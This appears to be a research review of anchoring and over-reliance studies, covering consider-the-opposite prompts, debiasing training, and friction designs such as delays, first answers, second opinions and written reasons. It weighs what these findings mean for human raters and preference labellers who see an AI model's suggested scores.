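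Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgement when people wrongly believe that something has biased them, because they "correct for an influence that does not exist". For example, a rater might read a response, decide that it deserves an 8, and only then notice that the model also suggested an 8. The rater has no bias to correct, but almost any response has a few flaws, and a rater who has to write them down may well enter a 7.

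The election experiment also conflicts with Chapman and Johnson's, in which students' estimates barely changed when they argued for the anchor. In the election experiment, arguing for the anchor moved estimates further in its direction, from +0.37 to +0.89 after the 80% anchor and from −0.39 to −0.67 after the 20% anchor. This may be because Chapman and Johnson asked for only one reason, which the anchor had probably already brought to mind, while giving three required some new thinking. If so, asking for three reasons against a model's answer should also have a larger effect than asking for one, and overcorrect more easily.

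### How many reasons to ask for

Asking people for more opposing reasons does not always reduce bias more. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know how something turned out, that they would have predicted it. Asking people for two reasons why events might have gone differently reduced the bias, but asking for ten did not. The usual explanation is that people think of two reasons easily but struggle to find ten, and they take that difficulty as a sign that the other outcome was never very likely. A rater who has to list ten objections to a model's answer might likewise run out after four and conclude that the answer must be right.

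The car experts were not asked for a set number of arguments, and they seem to have found more when the price was less plausible. They averaged 2.67 arguments against 5,000 marks and 1.33 against 2,800, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. Their estimates moved further from the high price (433 marks) than from the low one (263 marks). Among the experts who heard the high price, those with more arguments tended to give lower estimates, but the relationship was weak. There was no clear relationship among those who heard the low price.

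This is the most promising detail in the early experiments. If raters find few objections to a good answer and many to a bad one, the technique could reduce anchoring on the model's wrong answers more than on its correct ones, which is what a developer wants. Requiring a fixed number of objections could remove this advantage, because raters would have to come up with weak objections to good answers. It seems safer to ask for one or two and to accept "I can't think of any."

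### Averaging a first and a second answer

In all of these experiments, a judgement shaped by the arguments replaced the one the person would otherwise have made. Herzog and Hertwig instead had participants answer a factual question, consider how the answer might be wrong, and answer again, then combined the two answers. According to *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025), this improved judgements roughly ten times as much as simply having people answer twice.

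Averaging works best when the two answers err in opposite directions. If a treaty dates from 1871 and someone guesses first 1867 and then 1877, the average is 1872, which is better than either guess. Someone who just guesses again will probably repeat most of the first mistake, so the errors won't cancel. Assuming that the first answer was wrong encourages people to consider different answers. If their second guess overshoots, averaging it with the first corrects part of the error.

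But if people have seen an anchor before their first answer, averaging their first and second answers keeps some of its influence. Suppose a group's first estimates have an anchoring index of 0.47 and its second estimates 0.16, the two values from the car experiment. The averages then have an index of 0.32, so they are twice as sensitive to the anchor as the second estimates alone. Averaging is therefore more useful if the rater gives a first score before seeing the model's score. A developer also can't average a choice of A with a choice of B, although on a graded scale "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" would average to a tie.

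### Later tests and meta-analyses

The theory behind the technique has fared badly since 2000, but Bahník and Strack (2016) found some support for it in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They asked online workers whether New York's average *annual* temperature was above or below 102°F, and then asked for its average winter or summer temperature. The question raised estimates for winter, from 29.5°F to 35.1°F, but not for summer. A low anchor of −4°F lowered only the summer estimates. The result for the high anchor makes sense if it brings hot days to mind, because anyone estimating a summer temperature is already thinking of hot days. The result is hard to explain if people simply adjust from 102°F or read it as a hint.

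The experiment with the words "Mercedes" and "VW" came from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000). Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, tried to reproduce a central finding of that paper but found no evidence for selective accessibility in four experiments, or in a fifth that used a different method. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the older explanation, insufficient adjustment, and found no evidence that people adjust in one direction from an anchor.

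A newer idea is that anchors distort the scale. After someone has thought about 102°F, a mild temperature seems lower, so they use a higher number to express the same impression. On this view, arguing against the anchor shouldn't help much, but familiar points on the scale should. In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) tested this remedy on 388 people. Participants who had just estimated the weight of an elephant gave higher estimates for a donkey, and those who had just estimated the weight of a fox tended to give lower ones. When participants first pictured both the fox and the elephant on a scale of kilograms, neither animal noticeably shifted their estimates for the donkey. For raters who give scores, the equivalent would be a sample response that deserves a 3 and another that deserves a 9. This requires no arguments from the rater, and unlike consider-the-opposite,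 it doesn't push the score away from the model's.

The results of the debiasing experiments don't depend on any one theory being right, and the finding that debiasing can reduce anchoring has held up. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results and found an average anchoring effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they allowed for publication bias. Effects were smaller in studies that used a debiasing intervention. But studies with and without debiasing differ in other ways, and the results varied enormously, so this comparison can't show that debiasing caused the difference.

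*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses that problem with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people. Debiasing again reduced anchoring. Cognitive load (extra demands on people's attention while they judge) increased it, and incentives had little or no effect. A page break between the anchor and the estimate also made little or no difference, so a developer probably can't prevent anchoring by showing the model's score on one screen and asking for the rater's on the next. Adjustment and an explanation based on noise in people's judgements both fitted the results better than selective accessibility did. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included this experiment, so the two findings come from the same research project and are not independent.

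Consider-the-opposite is only one kind of debiasing, and these overall results don't show how much it contributes. In a survey experiment with British public managers and employees, though, a short version of the instruction reduced anchoring. As in nearly all of this research, participants gave a number rather than choosing between two responses.

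## Trials with working professionals and with lasting training

For the British experiment in *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,221 public employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About three in ten of the employees were managers. The experiment had about twenty times as many participants as the one with car experts, and its tasks resembled decisions made in public-sector jobs.

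In the first task, participants imagined running a town's public relations office and set the maximum number of working days that staff could take to answer a citizen's email. They first considered whether the limit should be higher or lower than a given number, either 2 or 90 days. In the second task, they rated an employee out of 100. They read that she had met most of her goals, had good interpersonal skills and had been moderately creative, and that they had given her either 51 or 91 the year before. Before answering, half of the participants gave two reasons why the number they had seen might be too low, if it was the low one, or too high, if it was the high one. The other half answered without giving reasons.

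The table shows the average answers. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Task | Anchor | No reasons | Two reasons | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | 2 | 3.69 | 5.20 | 0.43 |
| Days to answer an email | 90 | 23.73 | 19.00 | 0.26 |
| Performance rating | 51 | 69.69 | 71.73 | 0.23 |
| Performance rating | 91 | 88.24 | 81.56 | 0.76 |

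The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups fell from 20.0 days to 13.8 in the first task, and from 18.6 points to 9.8 in the second. The anchoring index fell from 0.23 to 0.16 and from 0.46 to 0.25. So the exercise removed about a third of the anchoring in one task and about half in the other, compared with two thirds for the car experts. The British figures are the better guide because each group had about 300 people, compared with 15 in the car study. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the gaps shrank by roughly 3 to 9 days and 7 to 11 points (95% confidence intervals).

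The survey software didn't let anyone continue without answering, and the researchers excluded only people with missing data. The results therefore include participants who wrote poor reasons, whereas Chapman and Johnson dropped students who did not follow the instructions. Nagtegaal and colleagues decided to ask for two reasons after testing the scenarios with a few academics and public employees, who found the first two easy but usually needed longer for a third.

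It is harder to say whether the answers became more accurate, because neither task had a correct answer and no group worked without an anchor. The UK's freedom of information law gives most public bodies 20 days to answer a request. If that is a sensible limit for emails too, people who saw 90 days were already close to it without the exercise, and people who saw 2 days were still far below it afterwards. In the rating task, a supervisor who gave someone 91 last year has reason to expect good work this year, so some of the anchor's influence that the exercise removed may have been reasonable.

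Managers and other employees sometimes reacted differently. After the 90-day anchor, giving reasons lowered the other employees' average limit from 25.8 to 19.5 days but barely changed the managers' (18.8 to 18.0). Managers may have known the rules better and so had less to correct. After last year's rating of 51, managers who gave reasons gave ratings 3.2 points higher than those who didn't. Among other employees the difference was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Giving reasons changed both groups' answers in the other two conditions. Nagtegaal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and had too few people to detect small effects, so the results don't show whether experience makes the technique work better.

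They also warn that the scenarios were simplified and fictional, and that the effect could be smaller in real decisions, which involve more information. They chose such controlled conditions partly because a technique that failed there would probably fail anywhere. Success there doesn't show that the technique would work in real decisions. Each scenario was a few sentences long, while a preference labeller may have to read several pages before they can argue against an answer.

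### Nobody knows which way the model is wrong

Everyone who saw 90 days had to explain why 90 might be too long, and everyone who saw 2 days had to explain why 2 might be too short. The researchers could give these instructions because they had chosen both numbers to be extreme. A developer who shows a rater a model's score of 8 doesn't know whether 8 is too high, too low or correct, and needs the rater to find out.

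Naming the direction may also have caused some of the change by itself. A person who has to explain why 90 days might be too long can guess that the question's writer thinks it is, and may answer lower without having thought of a good reason. The experiment had no group that read "90 days might be too long" without having to write anything, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the reasons.

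This matters even more if arguments simply push an estimate in the direction argued, as they seemed to do in the German election experiment. The gap then narrows only because people argue downwards from high anchors and upwards from low ones. If a coin toss decided which way each person argued, the pushes would cancel out and the average gap wouldn't shrink. In the British experiment people always argued away from the anchor, so we can't tell whether their arguments actually weakened it or just pushed the estimates the other way.

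A developer could ask an open question, such as "Why might this score be wrong?" Nagtegaal and colleagues decided against an open request because they read earlier research as showing that a specific one works better. With an open request, raters will probably argue in whichever direction they already lean. That could be useful if they have noticed something in the response, but it could also make them surer of a first impression. Asking for one reason why the score is too high and one why it is too low avoids steering the rater but takes more time.

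The model's record could also suggest whether to ask raters why a score is too high or why it is too low. If its scores are a point too high on average, asking why a score is too high will move raters in the right direction more often than not. But the developer could instead subtract a point from every suggested score before showing it, with no extra work for the rater.

In preference labelling, the direction in which to disagree seems obvious, because the only alternatives to "Response A is better" are a tie and "Response B is better." But nobody knows whether to disagree. If the model picks the better response nine times in ten, the instruction to consider the opposite makes labellers argue against the right answer 90% of the time. This does no harm if they notice how weak their arguments are. The British experiment provides little evidence on whether they would, because both anchors in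 the email task were extreme and it was easy to find a reasonable objection to either.

### Training people instead of prompting them

An on-screen instruction helps only while it is there. If people could learn to question an anchor without being prompted, the developer would not have to remind them every time. Trainers could also use practice questions with known answers, which would show them the direction of any error.

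Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018), tested a debiasing workshop with people judging their own work. They asked some developers whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200, then asked them all to estimate the figure. Of the 410 developers, 118 had just attended the workshop, which lasted two to three hours and covered cognitive biases, including anchoring. It described how biases distort estimates and gave some personal feedback on an example, but did not have developers practice arguing against an anchor.

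The researchers excluded three countries where estimates were unusually high or low, which left 272 developers. Without the workshop, developers who saw the high anchor reported an average of 92.9 lines per hour, and those who saw the low anchor reported 19.2. With the workshop, the averages were 37.7 and 13.2. The gap was two thirds smaller with the workshop, about the same reduction as for the car experts.

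The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor estimates was smaller after the workshop, but the average after the low anchor moved towards the anchor. The workshop had also covered over-optimism, so it may have taught developers to give lower figures whatever number they had seen. Because no estimate can be below zero, a general fall would narrow the gap even if the anchors had as much influence as before. Developers who saw the high anchor still gave estimates nearly three times as high as the others, down from nearly five times. The comparison group also came from an earlier series of experiments, so developers were not randomly assigned to the workshop.

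Other attempts to teach people about anchoring have done worse. Shepperd and colleagues cite a study of judgements in the oil and gas industry in which greater awareness of bias reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite a trial in public service in which an educational intervention failed to overcome anchoring. They also mention a 2016 experiment by Adame in which consider-the-opposite worked online as part of training. Their own results suggest that people don't need the training if they can see the prompt.

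Shepperd and colleagues tested developers straight after the workshop and acknowledge that the effect may not last. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested people again weeks later. They compared a computer game of about an hour with a half-hour video, both teaching people to consider alternatives. In the game, players made decisions as amateur detectives, learned how biased their choices had been, and practised on more problems.

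Only the second of their two experiments measured anchoring. The first measured confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the tendency to explain behaviour by personality rather than circumstances, and people's belief that they are less biased than others. In the second experiment, anchoring, measured with a set of questions, fell by 0.70 standard deviations immediately after the game and 0.80 immediately after the video. Twelve weeks later, it was still 0.63 below its starting level for the game and 0.66 below for the video. The game's feedback and practice made no detectable difference to anchoring, although the game reduced some other biases more than the video did.

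Everyone in the experiment received training, so the fall in bias might partly reflect practice at answering such questions. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which some people played training games and others watched an unrelated video. Both groups were less biased eight weeks later, but the video group improved less.

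Korteling and colleagues call the anchoring results in Morewedge's experiment meaningless because people's answers to the different anchoring questions did not agree well enough. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of agreement, was between 0.52 and 0.62, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. "Meaningless" seems too strong. Poor agreement makes it hard to tell which individuals anchor more than others, but random noise would not lower a whole group's average score. The lack of an untrained group is a more serious problem. Poor agreement also matters for training, because if someone who resists one anchor often gives in to the next, their score on practice questions is a weak guide to how they will judge a model's answers.

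In *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game*, by Lee, Dunbar and colleagues (2016), participants saw a slideshow lecture, played a game, or did both. According to Korteling and colleagues, only the combination reduced anchoring, and the improvement lasted four weeks. The game showed players opposing options that Lee and colleagues had written, so the study did not test what happens when people think up their own reasons.

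### Students who did not know it was a test

People who answer anchoring questions after a lesson on anchoring know what the researchers want to see, so a better test is whether they behave differently when nothing reminds them of the lesson. Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that followed people for at least two weeks or tested them in a realistic new setting. They found 12 studies, only one of which had properly tested people in a new setting.

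*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) measured confirmation bias, not anchoring. Graduate students at a French business school played the game from Morewedge's first experiment. Before or after the game, they also worked on a business case in an ordinary class, and nobody had connected the case to the training.

In the case, each student ran a motor racing team and chose whether to race or withdraw. The researchers adapted it from a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing, but the data showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. Students could see this only by comparing two graphs. Among untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students.

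That is a fall of 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. Korteling and colleagues call the evidence for transfer marginal, partly because they misread the 19% as the share of students who showed any benefit. The effect seems worth having from a single session of about an hour and a half. It also showed no clear sign of fading. 56.8% of students who had trained up to 11 days earlier raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained six or seven weeks earlier. This difference could easily be chance.

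The students had picked their own training dates, so those who trained early might already have been better decision-makers. Sellier and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 50 students who played the game within a day of the case. Half of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 85.7% of those who hadn't. With so few people, the size of the difference means little, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the result arose because better decision-makers trained early.

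Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing on average than untrained students (1.45 vs. 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23 vs. 1.08). Consider-the-opposite is meant to prompt more arguments against an answer, so the training may have worked in a different way. The students may also have written their arguments to justify a choice they had already made, as Sellier and colleagues acknowledge.

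Trained students paid no more attention to temperature in their write-ups than untrained students did, although temperature was the decisive fact. They were also less confident in their decisions. Both findings would fit the explanation that the game simply made students more cautious. Sellier and colleagues argue against this because the effect of training remained after they controlled for confidence, but a cautious person can be confident that withdrawing is right. A second case in which racing was the better choice would have helped to test this explanation. If trained students had withdrawn more often in that case too, the game would have made them more reluctant to race without improving their judgment. A labeller with the same habit would reject more of a model's correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

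### Doctors and alternative diagnoses

Medicine should be a good place to look for lasting training, because patients often arrive with a diagnosis that somebody else has made. A diagnosis is also a choice between categories, like a label, and not a number that a doctor can adjust slightly. Teachers of diagnosis use the term "cognitive forcing strategies" for rules that doctors apply to their own thinking, such as always asking what else the illness could be. (These differ from cognitive forcing functions, which is another name for friction.)

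The case for teaching such rules is weak. Shepperd and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Oliver, Oliver and Body on doctors and students in emergency medicine as finding no positive effect. The wording of the review's title is more cautious, with "poor evidence" on whether the teaching reduces errors. Poor evidence doesn't show that the teaching has no benefit, so the review gives a developer little reason either to adopt this kind of training or to rule it out.

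Nagtegaal and colleagues also mention a 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues that applied consider-the-opposite to the probability of a correct diagnosis. It targeted hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the answer all along. Removing this bias would help a doctor review a colleague's mistake fairly, but wouldn't show that the doctor makes fewer mistakes.

Medical expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent bias. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians, like patients, preferred different treatments depending on whether they read survival rates or death rates.

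The advantage of asking "What else could it be?" rather than why a diagnosis is wrong is that it doesn't imply the diagnosis is wrong. But it helps only if the right illness comes to mind. Preference labellers don't have this problem because the alternative is already on the screen. Their difficulty is judging whether it is better, and listing alternatives doesn't help them do that.

### From an exercise to a day's work

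Nagtegaal's participants each wrote four reasons, two per scenario. A labeller required to write a reason for every comparison might write hundreds in a week, and would probably start to reuse phrases such as "may contain errors." None of these trials measured whether writing the hundredth reason still changes a person's judgement. The British result is therefore better evidence about the first few items in a labelling session than about the rest.

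Training avoids the need to write a reason for each comparison and could take less time. If writing a reason takes 30 seconds, doing so for 1,000 comparisons adds more than eight hours of work. A workshop of two and a half hours takes as long as writing 300 reasons, so it saves time beyond 300 comparisons, provided that it works as well and its effect lasts.

How long the effect of training lasts probably depends on what people do afterward. Morewedge's participants returned to ordinary life for twelve weeks. Labellers would spend those weeks looking at model suggestions. If the model is good, most of these would be correct, and labellers could easily learn again that accepting them is safe. Aczel and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing*, criticised most studies for measuring only immediate changes, and also tested their own training. According to Korteling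 and colleagues, no single bias showed a significant lasting improvement four weeks later, although a combined score for four statistical errors improved for one type of training.

If the model's suggestion is wrong in every practice item, raters can get full marks by rejecting everything, and they may keep doing so at work. Including correct suggestions at roughly the rate raters will see on the job would reward them for telling good suggestions from bad.

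A developer could test such training unannounced, as Sellier and colleagues did. The developer would train a randomly chosen group of raters and, some weeks later, mix items with known answers into every rater's normal work. Some items would come with a wrong suggestion and others with a correct one, so the developer could compare any increase in wrong suggestions rejected with any increase in correct ones rejected.

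## Experiments that slow people down before they accept AI advice

Training works only if raters remember it, but a developer can build friction into the labelling screen so that every rater encounters it on every item. Experiments on friction usually use an AI's answer as the anchor, so they resemble rating work more closely than experiments with used cars or election forecasts do. However, most forms of friction don't ask people to argue against the answer.

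### What each form of friction requires

| Form of friction | Procedure | What the person must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The advice appears only after a fixed wait | Nothing |
| Advice on request | The advice appears only if the person clicks a button | A click |
| Required first answer | The person answers, sees the advice and may then revise | An answer of their own |
| Question about the advice | The person answers a question, such as what the advice assumes | An answer to that question |
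| Written justification | The person accepts or rejects the advice and writes why | Reasons for their decision |
| Consider-the-opposite | The person writes why the advice may be wrong, then decides | Counterarguments |

Only consider-the-opposite always prompts raters for counterarguments. Raters who must answer before seeing the AI's answer will have some reasons for their own, which become counterarguments if the AI disagrees. But if the rater and the AI have made the same mistake, the procedure gives the rater no reason to doubt it. When raters must justify their decision in writing, only those who reject the advice write objections to it. Those who accept it write reasons in its favour, and writing supporting reasons did not reduce overconfidence in the 1980 trivia experiment.

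*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that withholding an AI's recommendation while showing explanatory information only partly helps people consider other options, because the explanations still concern only the machine's own decision.

### Choosing ingredients with a faulty assistant

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the first three forms in the table. They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Workers made both choices from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

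In one design, workers had no AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs slowed workers down by making them click to see the suggestion, answer first and then update, or wait 30 seconds. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two randomly chosen designs and judged 12 scored pictures with each.

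The table shows how often workers chose the right ingredient to remove. The figures for pictures where the AI was right are rough calculations from the published averages.

| | No AI | Saw advice at once | Met friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

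Friction reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. It also recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions, so workers with friction still did much worse on pictures where the AI was wrong than workers with no AI. For the complete decision, which included finding the best replacement, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 3% to 9%. Over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, but this could be due to chance.

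Accuracy where the AI was right seems to have fallen by about 5 points. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports reduced reliance on correct predictions in this experiment. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the 19-point gain on its errors only slightly outweighed the 5-point loss elsewhere, and overall accuracy hardly changed. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same gain and loss would have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points.

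The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly from one another. If a 30-second wait works as well as giving an answer first, it could suit labelling, because a labeller with two long responses to read can read them during the wait. The wait would then add almost no time and would only mean that the labeller reads the responses before seeing the AI's advice.

People often cite this experiment as showing that users dislike what helps them. The stronger evidence for this is a correlation: workers who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. The average ratings are weaker evidence. Workers found the designs with friction more complex (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64), but they were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), and that difference could be chance.

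Buçinca and colleagues also divided workers by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, friction raised the accuracy of complete decisions from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. Only the increase among high scorers was statistically significant. Accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove rose by more similar amounts, 21 percentage points among high scorers and 17 among low scorers. Because the researchers analysed each group separately, these results are weak evidence that friction helps one group more than the other.

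Later papers sometimes misdescribe the conditions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that Buçinca and colleagues required users to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong, but none of the three reported designs did this. Buçinca and colleagues mention asking people to rule out an alternative as an example of friction from other fields, and they say the experiment included three more designs whose results they leave out. Their reported results support delaying the AI's advice, showing it only on request, and having people answer first, but don't show whether counterarguments work better.

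In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues gave people only part of the explanation for an AI's suggestion, so that they had to work out the rest. This reduced over-reliance on the AI in two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar.

### Answering before the advice appears

Requiring labellers to answer before they see the AI's answer is the most natural way to slow them down, because they have to choose an answer anyway. The AI's answer can still influence their final one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates, then moved them an average of 51% of the way to the AI's value after seeing it. They gave the AI somewhat more weight under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, so this figure alone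 doesn't show over-reliance.

In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made a first diagnosis and then received an AI's recommendation by voice. The odds of changing their diagnosis were about 230 times as high when the AI contradicted it as when the AI confirmed it. The ratio is so large partly because people have little reason to change a confirmed answer. The decision times are more informative, averaging 6.0 seconds after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. People evidently noticed the disagreement, but six seconds is little time to work out whether they or the AI were right.

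*To Rely or Not to Rely?* added more friction to this procedure. Its 400 participants answered two hard law school admission test questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and answered again. Some saw a warning to check the advice, some saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted, and some got hints instead of a direct answer. A comparison group saw the plain advice.

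These additions reduced over-reliance, mostly because people followed the advice less in general, including when it would have improved their answers. Only the warning made people better at deciding when to follow the model, and only on the law questions. Hints helped people stick with their own answer when it was better, but took significantly longer to work through. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had decided correctly. This would be a problem for a developer who gives more weight to confident labels.

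Unlike the rearrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, that experiment cannot show how much answering first helped, because all its participants did so.

Another advantage of first answers is that the developer can keep them. If a labeller preferred response B but switched after seeing that the assistant preferred A, the developer has both an independent label and a record of the assistant's influence. The developer could train on the independent labels and have an expert review the pairs where labellers switched. But if the developer always trains on the first answers, there is little reason to show labellers the assistant's verdict.

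### Second opinions

Another way to make people hesitate is to show them someone else's verdict next to the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this on a task much like labelling with suggested labels. Online workers read 20 film reviews of 280 to 300 words and decided whether each was positive or negative. Every review came with an AI's verdict, which was right for 15 of the 20. Some workers also saw another worker's verdict, without any reasons.

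In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance. When the opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The fall was about twice the rise, but with this AI it had to be three times the rise for accuracy to break even. Accuracy didn't change significantly. In a second experiment, with 516 people, two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group that saw only the AI's verdict. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI.

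A third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request, and most people never asked for one. Among the 31 who asked at least once and got opinions that usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no such option. Their under-reliance was not significantly higher. But people who choose to ask may be more careful in ways that matching on background characteristics can't capture. Among everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

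Asking for an opinion can help only if people can tell when they need one, and they were not very good at this. People who asked at least once for an opinion from the workers who usually agreed with the AI did so on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

The median worker spent 176 seconds on the whole first experiment, and the reviews came to at least 5,600 words, so most people can't have read them in full. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have taken disagreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out which verdict was right. A hurried labeller might do the same.

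### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts that tell people what to think about, using material closer in length to what labellers read. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising user reviews of a productivity app. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task. The researchers planted an error in three of the five plans and carried it through to the draft. In the app task, the draft was 521 words long, and people had 971 words of reviews to check it against.

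After a first look, one group had to state the assumption behind at least one step of the plan, either choosing from options GPT-4o had written or entering their own. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the draft and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

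Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference. But neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt, so the results don't establish that either one reduced over-reliance. There was also no sign that people rejected more good drafts, since under-reliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and none of the differences in under-reliance were significant.

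In the raw results, accuracy was highest with the assumptions prompt, followed by both prompts, no prompt and the what-if prompt. After adjustment for people's traits and the task, this order reverses exactly, and the assumptions prompt does significantly worse than no prompt. Tasks with planted errors also switch from lower to higher accuracy. An adjustment would not normally reverse every comparison, so the statistical model may have predicted wrong answers where the researchers meant it to predict right ones. If so, the assumptions prompt did help. Either reading is hard to rely on without a correction or a repeat of the experiment.

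The what-if prompt comes closer to consider-the-opposite because it asks people to imagine the plan failing. But a step can be critical to a plan without being wrong, and people can describe what would happen if it failed without checking whether it has. For a labeller, a comparable question would be "What would follow if this dosage were wrong?", which is much less useful than "Is this dosage wrong?" In a separate set of interviews, one person said the prompt "interrupted my thought process".

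### Writing a reason for every decision

The most encouraging result comes from *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. One group of 65 students simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

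Writing reasons reduced students' acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%, and acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw. Students accepted 81% of the sound suggestions without writing reasons and 86% when they wrote them, a difference that could be chance, so there was no sign that writing reasons made them reject more good advice.

The students' reasons were often poor. One student accepted the suggestion with made-up references because "extra evidence always nice", and some wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion. But most students who rejected the suggestion with an illogical reading of results correctly identified the mistake. This suggests that writing reasons helps most when raters can find the flaw in the text without outside knowledge.

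Tao and colleagues cannot tell whether the reasons or the extra time made the difference. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. A third group that had to wait about 20 seconds before each decision would have helped separate the two explanations.

Students had to justify rejections as well as acceptances, so neither choice saved them any writing. This design is worth copying, because labellers who have to give a reason only when they disagree with the assistant have an incentive to agree, and vice versa. Consider-the-opposite avoids this problem if labellers have to write their objections before they choose.

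### More sceptical, or better at spotting errors

Slowing people down can make them less willing to follow an AI's advice in general, or it can help them notice when the advice is wrong. If it only makes them more sceptical, the log-odds of following the advice should fall by about the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong.

| Change in the log-odds of following the AI | AI right | AI wrong |
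|---|---|---|
| Delay, request or first answer (Buçinca and colleagues) | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Second opinion that disagrees with the AI (Lu and colleagues) | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Written reasons (Tao and colleagues) | +0.4 | −1.3 |

The figures for Buçinca and colleagues are approximate because they come from group averages. The figures for Lu and colleagues are for opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI.

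Disagreeing second opinions seem only to have made people more sceptical of the AI, since they reduced reliance by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The limited selectivity came from the other workers, who disagreed with 18% of the AI's correct verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. The effect of written reasons looks much more like better judgement, and the effects of the three designs in the meal experiment fall somewhere in between.

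The tasks may explain part of this pattern. Students knew their own proposals well, and the researchers had designed the flaws so that students could find them. In the meal experiment, the ingredient the AI had missed was visible in the picture. Someone skimming a long film review was much less likely to find a specific reason to think the AI was wrong. So these three studies don't show that written reasons would beat a second opinion on the same task.

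### How close these tasks come to rating

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that studies of over-reliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. Those decisions fairly closely resemble oversight work such as checking whether a claim is true. They are less like preference labelling, where both responses may be acceptable and the labeller may have to weigh a clearer explanation against a more complete one. Friction may still change preference labels, but none of these experiments can show whether it improves them.

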